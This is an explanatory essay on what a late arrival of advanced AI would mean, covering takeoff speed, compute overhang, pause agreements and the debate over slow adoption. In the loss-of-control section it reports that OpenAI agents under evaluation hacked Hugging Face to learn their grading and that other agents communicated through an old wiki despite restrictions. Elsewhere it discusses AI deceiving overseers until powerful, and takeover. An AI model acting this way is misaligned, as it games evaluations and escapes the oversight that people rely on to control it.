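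So slow progress wasn't the official reason for any of these steps. Sriram Krishnan came closest to giving that reason when he dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. Officials don't always give their real reasons, and disappointment with GPT-5 may have made it easier to oppose regulation. But the opposition began before GPT-5 came out. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In the same month, an attempt to ban state AI laws through a US budget bill failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

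Rapid progress, on the other hand, has changed what officials ask for. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government bodies urged industry to replace its encryption quickly, even though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Anthropic, the government was referring to weaknesses that AI had helped to find. Eight large technology companies backed the request the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They could offer a practical plan because NIST had started work ten years earlier, when the danger still looked distant.

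## Does it matter why AI is late?

How useful the extra years are depends partly on what caused the delay. A ban after an accident and a long run of failed experiments could each delay AI until 2042, but they would leave the world with different amounts of unused computing power, different developers in the lead and different research to draw on.

Daniel Kokotajlo ran into this problem in 2022, in a comment on Eli Lifland's forecast that the risk falls slowly as the date gets later. Kokotajlo expected AGI much sooner than the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano did, and he thought humanity would probably be all right if their later dates were correct. Yet his estimate of the risk from AGI arriving in 20 years was higher than he had expected. AGI could arrive in 2042 because Cotra and Christiano were right, but it could also arrive then in what he called "weird" worlds, such as one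 where a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a 15-year ban that lasts until North Korea builds AGI. He thought such a world would be more dangerous because AI would be cheaper to build, takeoff would be faster and there would be more overhang, meaning unused resources, such as chips, that allow a sudden jump once an obstacle is gone. He added that he was very unconfident about the risk at later dates.

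Two people can agree about how dangerous each kind of delay is and still disagree about the risk if AI arrives in a given year. Suppose both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI is late because it is hard to build, and at 50% if it is late because of a ban that somebody eventually breaks. One of them always thought AI was hard to build. If it arrives in 2042, she is 90% sure that difficulty was the reason, so her estimate of the risk is 23%. The other expected AI by 2030, so he thinks it 60% likely that a ban was the reason, and his estimate is 38%.

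In November 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. If none exists by 2035, they will have to consider the possibility that somebody deliberately slowed it.

### The problem is harder than people thought

The most reassuring explanation for a delay is that each improvement in AI takes more work than people expected. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that takeoff would then probably be slower too. If every step takes twice as long as expected, AI forecast to arrive in five years arrives in ten, and a takeoff expected to last one year lasts two.

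Forethought also gives a less obvious reason. AI can speed up its own improvement by writing better software, designing better chips or running the factories that make them. Software can improve much faster than anyone can build a factory, and AI will probably automate the faster kinds of work first. If better software were enough to start a runaway cycle, the cycle would probably start early. A cycle that starts late is more likely to depend on making chips, which takes longer than improving software.

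The danger from AI depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) measures this speed by how many years of ordinary technological progress would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work. In a fast takeoff, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then invents technologies that would have taken people centuries. A slow takeoff takes years because AI first has to automate the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on. A six-month lead matters little if technology advances at its usual pace, but it could decide who rules the world if those six months bring centuries of progress in weapons. Many people who aren't worried about extinction expect no takeoff. Cotra suspects that takeoff is now the main disagreement about AI risk, since even many sceptics expect AGI soon.

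A slow takeoff in this sense would still be fast by historical standards, because it would make the world unrecognisable within years. But it would give governments more warning, and Forethought expects it would also give them more time to use AI systems of roughly human ability, which people can still control, to work on the problems that stronger systems will cause.

One counterargument, which Kokotajlo credits to Christiano and finds convincing, is that a slow takeoff makes AI arrive sooner. Suppose transformative AI takes ten years of research at the human pace. If AI doesn't help until the work is finished, transformative AI arrives abruptly after ten years. If AI doubles the speed of research once half the work is done, the second half takes two and a half years, and transformative AI arrives more gradually, after seven and a half. By this argument, a late arrival could be a sign that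 AI helped little along the way and that its effects will come all at once.

Kokotajlo accepted both arguments, and they are compatible. For a given amount of work, help from early AI systems makes advanced AI arrive sooner and more gradually. If more work is needed, it arrives later and takeoff is slower. Whether a later arrival means a faster or slower takeoff therefore depends on the cause of the delay. By late 2026 AI was already speeding up AI research considerably, at least at Anthropic, so a world where AI is no help until the end is no longer possible. A long delay from here would be better evidence that the remaining steps are hard.

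But the difficulty may not be spread evenly. Researchers might be missing a single idea, such as a way to give AI good judgement about which experiments to run. In that case the whole delay comes before AI's arrival, and the steps after it are no harder than expected. Factories keep making chips during the delay, so there are far more chips to run AI on when someone has the idea. Takeoff could then be faster than if AI had arrived on time.

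### Chips, money or peace run short

AI could also be late because a war cuts off the supply of chips or because investors lose patience. Neither would make the problem any harder. What happens when the shortage ends depends on which resources ran out and which kept growing.

If chips are scarce but researchers keep working, better methods accumulate, and companies can apply several years of them at once when chips are plentiful again. If money is scarce, hardware may accumulate instead, because data centres remain when the companies that built them fail, and somebody can buy them cheaply. A long war could stop both kinds of progress, leaving few unused methods and little unused hardware.

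Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains why a surplus of hardware is dangerous, as summarized in *Superintelligence 27*. The more hardware people have, the less they need to understand to build a superintelligence, because they can rely on brute force. The intelligence explosion is also likely to be faster, which leaves people less opportunity to respond, and it is harder to limit how much hardware the AI can reach. Small projects have a better chance of success, and Bostrom expected them to be less careful. A fast explosion also makes it more likely that a single authority ends up in charge and can prevent later conflicts, which Bostrom saw as an advantage, though whether it is one depends on who that authority is.

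A shortage of chips might produce less overhang than this suggests, because researchers need chips to find better methods too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress in algorithms as dependent on computing power for experiments. If spending on computing grows more slowly up to 2030, as OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending imply, the model predicts that AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast is already outdated because it starts from METR's seven-month doubling time, and the recent trend is about twice as fast. The model also assumes that AI can't set off a runaway cycle through better software alone. But if the model is right about how methods improve, a chip shortage slows nearly everything, and the only methods that accumulate are those researchers can test on few chips.

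How the shortage ends also matters. If new factories open one at a time over ten years, companies will use up any backlog of methods gradually. A peace treaty that releases a large stock of chips in one month would be more likely to cause a jump.

A financial crash would also affect the people working on safety. Forethought expects them to be fairly rich if AI comes soon, because of investments in AI companies, but thinks those companies are more likely to collapse in value if AI takes longer. A crash could therefore slow the growth of the safety field, which is one of the main benefits of extra time.

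### Developers or governments slow down on purpose

A deliberate delay seems the safest kind, since people who slow down on purpose presumably mean to use the time. For example, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In his statement, reprinted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that the main reasons were to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and to improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he would extend the delay if he wasn't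 satisfied with safety progress by January.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than a year. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, and what its researchers learn in those six weeks will still be available in January.

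The group estimated larger effects for another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. He suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. The estimates below assume that the waiting periods apply throughout takeoff.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
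| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model and got similar results for superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written earlier in the autumn that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't delay superintelligence that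 long.

Anthropic's delay could change more than the arrival date. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment projects. Better security matters too. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher if an American company developed one soon. Two or three days would be worth very little by themselves, but the extra alignment research and protection against theft might be worth more. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell.

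### Whom the slowdown binds

When one company slows down, the others don't have to. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post used an example to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone doubles the risk from 20% to 40%. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same calculation, and if they all do, nobody stops. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), acknowledging that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing everyone at once.

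In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI down but calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

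In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. Some domestic rules lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the risk for the world. For example, a monthly limit on risk slows the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up with very capable AI of its own. Rules that reserve a share of computing power for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly across takeoff.

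An agreement between both countries avoids this problem but creates an overhang. Chip factories keep running during a pause on research, so a country that secretly breaks the agreement can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. The other country then has less time to react, and both have to spend more on monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

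The AI Futures Project itself proposes a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, and in the version Gan discusses, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. By his calculation, such a pause would need far cheaper monitoring, faster responses or a joint commitment to safety research. All his figures describe an invented scenario, and he says they aren't estimates of what either country can do.

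The same model can show what happens when a pause ends. Without a pause, takeoff lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, but research speeds up only with its square root, so it doubles every year. The total amount of research that takeoff requires is fixed. If everyone pauses for p months at the beginning, takeoff then lasts T months, where

2^(p/12) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

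| Length of pause | Length of takeoff afterwards | How much later takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | – |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

These results depend on Gan's assumptions, including that companies keep buying chips at the same rate throughout the pause, which is unlikely over five years if they can't use them for research. But the pattern matches Kokotajlo's fear about bans, since a one-year pause gains only five months and shortens takeoff by more than a third.

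Companies don't have to use the extra chips this way. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), points out that after a one-year pause a laboratory could keep to its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest could go to safety research. An overhang therefore makes takeoff faster only if people are free to use it for that, as they are when an agreement ends suddenly or somebody breaks it.

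### Present methods stall and others replace them

Today's leading AI systems begin by learning from human text, and if superintelligence comes soon, it will probably come from this approach. If the approach reaches its limits, AI could be late because somebody has to invent a different one. Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to think that a later arrival might be more dangerous. A system that has read an enormous amount of human writing already understands deeply what people value, so it is relatively easy to train it to act accordingly. A system that learned from scratch by winning strategy games such as StarCraft would probably be much harder to teach.

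Existing safety research would also lose some of its value. Much of it depends on features of language models, such as reasoning in words that people can read. In the earlier example, safety research lowered a 20% risk by 10% a year, to 7.4% after ten years. If present AI methods stall and only the last three years of research apply to their replacement, the risk is 14.8%. If the replacement also starts out more dangerous, at 30%, the risk after the ten-year delay is 22.2%, slightly above the original 20%.

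This argument has weaknesses. Companies increasingly train language models by rewarding success at tasks, so the advantage of starting with human text may shrink even if the present methods never stall. The next approach could also be safer, for instance because engineers might understand it better than they understand today's models. Nobody can compare the danger of today's systems with that of systems that don't exist yet. Still, the argument is a good reason not to assume that every year of safety research before a later arrival will help, whatever form the AI takes.

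The table sets out the likely effects of each cause. Some causes take up two rows because their effects depend on the circumstances.

| Why AI is late | Takeoff speed | Overhang | Developers | Existing safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is harder | Probably slower | Small | More time for others to catch today's leaders | Mostly relevant |
| One idea is missing | As fast as expected, or faster | Large, if chip production continues | Whoever has the idea first | Depends on the idea |
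| Chips, money or peace run short | Slow at first, with a possible jump when the shortage ends | Methods or hardware, depending on what ran short | Fewer large companies, perhaps more small projects | Mostly relevant, but funding may fall |
| One company or country slows down | Almost unchanged | Small | Rivals gain ground | Relevant, if rivals use it |
| All leading countries slow down | Faster once the agreement ends, unless they agree on limits | Large, if chip production continues | Anyone outside the agreement or secretly breaking it | Relevant, with more time to improve |
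| New methods replace present ones | Unknown | Chips that also suit the new methods | Possibly new companies or countries | Partly lost |

These causes can also occur together. Investors might lose patience because present methods had stalled, and a government might pause AI during a war.

### Who would lead in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Whatever causes a delay, other things change in the meantime, including who is ahead. Forethought's note compares three scenarios, in which AI takes over all of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

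In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI. Takeoff is fast because it depends mostly on software. Few governments use AI much, and no binding international agreement covers it. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, perhaps after a short period of disappointment and low investment. People have had about ten years to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower still. People concerned about safety have had nearly 20 more years to work out a strategy than in the 2027 scenario, but they may have less influence over the developers, particularly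 if the leading projects are in China.

Forethought thinks the risk of AI taking over is probably lower if AI arrives later. More people and money will have gone into preventing a takeover, and other sciences will have advanced. Takeoff will probably also be slower. This matters because many safety methods use a trusted, weaker AI to watch or train a stronger one, and they work less well if the stronger one is too much more capable. Forethought weighed these points against the possible safety of present methods and still judged lower risk "quite likely".

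But avoiding a takeover doesn't guarantee a good future, and if there is no takeover, later AI may make a good future less likely. The note's two estimators, Mia and Will, both guessed the chance of clearing each of four further hurdles, assuming that AI hasn't taken over and that the world has cleared the earlier ones.

| Chance of | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
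| No tiny group controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Society thinking its values through and striking fair bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

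The last row multiplies the four guesses. (Forethought gives 14% for Mia's 2045 figure, but her guesses multiply to about 16%. The order of the dates is the same either way.) Both estimators give the future its highest value at the middle date, mainly for political reasons. Mia puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage over every other country at 85%, 55% and 35% for the three dates, and the chance of a coup if it does at 22%, 10% and 7%. She puts China's chance of gaining such an advantage at 10%, 30% and 50%, with about a 50% chance that a tiny group (fewer than 20 people) would then hold all the power. By her estimates, about four fifths of the danger of a tiny group taking control in 2027 comes from a coup in the United States, while about nine tenths of it in 2045 comes from China gaining a decisive advantage.

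An AI-assisted coup that put fewer than 20 people in permanent control of the world could well count as an AI catastrophe. So a delay from 2035 to 2045 might make an AI takeover less likely but such a coup more likely. By Mia's guesses, the chance of clearing all four hurdles is about 1.75 times as high in 2035 as in 2045. On her numbers, if the chance of avoiding an AI takeover in 2035 is above 57%, waiting until 2045 would leave the world worse off even if it eliminated the risk of takeover.

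All of these numbers are rough, and Mia and Will both describe some of theirs as guesses or say they have little confidence in them. Some also depend on contestable judgements about how China would use its power. Before the exercise, Mia and Will thought the future would probably be better if AI came later. Afterwards, they warned that they could easily have put the peak at 2027 if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

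## Does slow adoption protect against catastrophe?

AI's capabilities can arrive late, or they can arrive on time and then spread slowly through firms, governments and daily life. Computer chess is an example of a capability that arrived late, but most histories of late technology are about slow spread. Electric generators worked well enough when Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, yet they barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

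People who cite the slow adoption of electricity to argue that an AI catastrophe is far off assume that the danger, like the productivity gains, will come only with adoption. This is true of only some dangers.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case that AI adoption will be slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today but think it will take decades to transform the economy.

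"AI as Normal Technology" separates the development and spread of AI into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Application turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. In adoption, people and organisations change how they work to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

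Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test. For example, the medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

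Caution also slows the development of applications. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because companies couldn't safely put thousands of half-trained cars on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument depends on distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. An organisation can give a system only the permissions its task requires, monitor what it does and shut it down automatically if it crosses a limit. The organisation can also require the system to work reliably on minor tasks before giving it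 more important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

They also expect careless companies to do worse in the market. Among driverless car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. They admit that social media went differently, partly because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused harm than that a car did.

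In this view, benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed at which AI methods improve matters little. This differs from arguing that AI is safe because its capabilities are arriving later than forecast. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that anyone who had adopted their view because of GPT-5 had possibly misunderstood it. They expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

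They added that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The economic argument is that better AI won't remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first working out how to give it the right aims. So a reader can accept that AI will change the economy slowly and still think AI is very dangerous, as the journalist Derek Thompson did in 2026.

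For the dangers that remain, they recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience measures include stronger computer security, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which would all help no matter what AI turns out to be like. They oppose relying on nonproliferation, the restriction of powerful AI to a few organisations, because one stolen model or cheaper training method could defeat it.

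### Superhuman AI before ordinary AI has spread

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, accepts that adoption is hard but draws a different conclusion. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He then estimates how long after AGI several later developments will happen.

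| Development after AGI | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
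| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander concludes that superhuman AI will probably exist before AGI has finished spreading. A rough calculation from his figures, treating the first two rows as independent, gives superhuman AI nearly a two-in-three chance of coming first, though comparing the two medians alone doesn't quite prove his conclusion. If he is right, a few companies could have much stronger AI while most of the world is still learning to use human-level AI.

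Adoption still matters to his estimate of the danger. He thinks people will probably lose the ability to stop AI only once superhuman AI has spread widely or a much stronger superintelligence has spread to some unknown extent. He describes his figure for this as a hand-wavy combination of the others. Slow adoption could therefore postpone the danger even on his assumptions, though not necessarily for long enough for people to learn to control the stronger system.

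Alexander also expects AI to speed up its own adoption. A firm that bought computers had to hire people to install and maintain them, but a firm that buys AGI could have the AGI do that work. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the remaining obstacles are legal and organisational, so more capable AI won't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Alexander counters that regulation delayed Waymo by only about five years.

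A deeper disagreement is over whether AI can become much more capable than people who use AI as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, except in a few areas like chess where calculating speed decides the outcome. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Alexander thinks superhuman persuasion would be the easiest way for AI to become unstoppable, and could come before wide adoption or full superintelligence. A system that can talk people into giving it power would be much harder to contain by limiting its permissions.

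### Which dangers need adoption?

The question for each danger is who has to adopt AI before it can happen.

| Danger | Who has to adopt AI | Effect of slow adoption by everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a small group | The attackers | Neither delays nor reduces it |
| AI speeding up its own development | One AI company | May delay it a little |
| Loss of control of an internal system | One AI company | Doesn't delay it, but may limit the damage |
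| Economic dependence on AI | Much of the economy | Delays it, and may reduce it |
| Military use | One country's armed forces | Neither delays nor reduces it |

Misuse is the clearest case in which slow adoption doesn't protect against catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede this. Replying to Thompson in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they wrote that attackers don't need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal gang doesn't need procurement approval and can tolerate software errors. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. People who want to make a biological weapon, for example, still need materials, special equipment and practical skill, which governments can make harder to get. These obstacles offer some protection,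 but they don't depend on how slowly hospitals and law firms adopt AI.

AI can also speed up AI research without spreading beyond the company that builds it. That company gets the strongest models first and has staff who know how to use them. Willison cites OpenAI's account of how its researchers' use of coding agents grew rapidly in 2026. Slow adoption elsewhere could delay this process, because customers help pay for the chips that research needs. But slow adoption would have little effect if investors were willing to replace the missing revenue.

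Slow adoption outside an AI company doesn't help settle how far recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one, can go inside it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI fully able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it to produce superintelligence, because a better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the system. But they acknowledge, in a footnote to their 2025 newsletter article, that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

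A company can lose control of an AI system before it releases the system or any customer adopts it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions.

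These incidents seem to count against the claim that risks come mainly from deployment. One could reasonably reply that running an agent on a networked computer already counts as deploying it, and that tighter permissions would have stopped the agent. But by that definition, a single company can deploy an agent in an afternoon, so the decades that electricity took to spread are irrelevant.

Slow adoption might still limit what an escaped system could do, because there would be fewer robots for it to direct and fewer organisations used to taking instructions from AI. But it could attack ordinary computers, which are already in wide use. Testing a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones also works badly if the system behaves well only until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's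 internals and use other AI to detect it. The UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which suggests this problem is getting more difficult.

Slow adoption helps most against economic dependence. If AI ran most companies and government offices, people might be unable to take back control even if they wanted to. This can't happen until AI has spread widely, so slow adoption delays it. It also reduces the danger if people learn from early failures which decisions to keep for themselves. If they hand over the same decisions later, slow adoption only postpones the danger.

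Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe. An army can adopt a system while the civilian economy ignores it, and fear of a rival may push it to accept risks that a hospital wouldn't. In their own comparison with nuclear technology, countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, which provoked a public backlash in many countries because accidents do their damage at home. Slow civilian adoption would not delay the danger from military AI. Armed forces can be slow buyers too, though, and if they are as cautious with AI as airlines are, that would delay it.

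### Fast inside AI companies, slow outside them

Recent evidence supports both sides, partly because the two sides are describing different places. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic favours Alexander. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's statement a year earlier that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark goes much further, saying he now reluctantly believes that AI will come to do AI research from end to end.

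Narayanan and Kapoor have also accepted some of the evidence of faster progress. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) objected that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't checked whether the agents copied existing code. But they agreed that there was mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

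Other results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. That gap is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that benchmarks are a poor measure of usefulness at work. Epoch also found that the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. If that is also true in AI research, full automation could be further away than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests.

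Adoption figures depend heavily on what one counts. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In August 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and spending has grown rapidly since. But although OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026, that is still less than a thousandth of world output.

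The wider economy had changed little by spring 2026. Thompson, who worries about AI's dangers, agreed that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In November, Vinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) described people as taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

These economic figures can't show who is right about catastrophe. Employment should look fairly normal for years if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but it should also look fairly normal if Alexander is, because he expects AI to become superhuman before it has taken over half of knowledge work. The better evidence is whether AI-led research keeps accelerating inside AI companies and whether those companies can control the systems it produces.

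### Defences spread slowly too

Slow adoption has at least two disadvantages for safety. The first is that the world may get less warning. If people put a flawed AI in charge of an important system, it might cause a frightening accident while it was still too weak to take over, and governments might then act. Alexander gives a 50% chance of such a warning before people lose the ability to stop AI. One of his reasons for doubt is that people will probably be slow to give AI control of anything dangerous. A superintelligence might therefore appear in a laboratory before any such accident, and it would probably be clever enough to wait until it could take over.

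The second drawback of slow adoption is that it also delays defenders. Suppose a new model is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Attackers start using it three months after its release, while a hospital needs three years to buy a similar tool, train its staff and fix the weaknesses the tool finds.

| Hospital's situation | Time exposed to attack |
|---|---|
| Starts when the model is released and takes three years | 33 months |
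| Gets access six months before release and takes three years | 27 months |
| Starts when the model is released and takes one year | 9 months |

In this example, early access helps, but faster adoption by the hospital helps four times as much. If the model arrives two years late and the hospital does nothing until then, the hospital is still exposed for 33 months. Slow adoption of AI in general would make this worse if the shortages of staff, money and modern equipment that caused it also delayed the hospital's defences but didn't slow attackers.

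Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about computer security in the long run. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because defenders have better access to their own systems. In their reply to Thompson, however, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might upset this balance for a while, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, a few months after the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor consider restrictions on the best models a weak substitute for defence, because openly available models are only months behind.

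Their remedy is to help defenders adopt AI faster, for example by paying for AI-assisted security tests at hospitals and power companies as well as at technology firms. Yet they describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and blame procedures and vetoes that have accumulated over decades. Such procedures can protect patients from an unreliable diagnostic tool, but they can also delay software that would find security flaws in a hospital's network.
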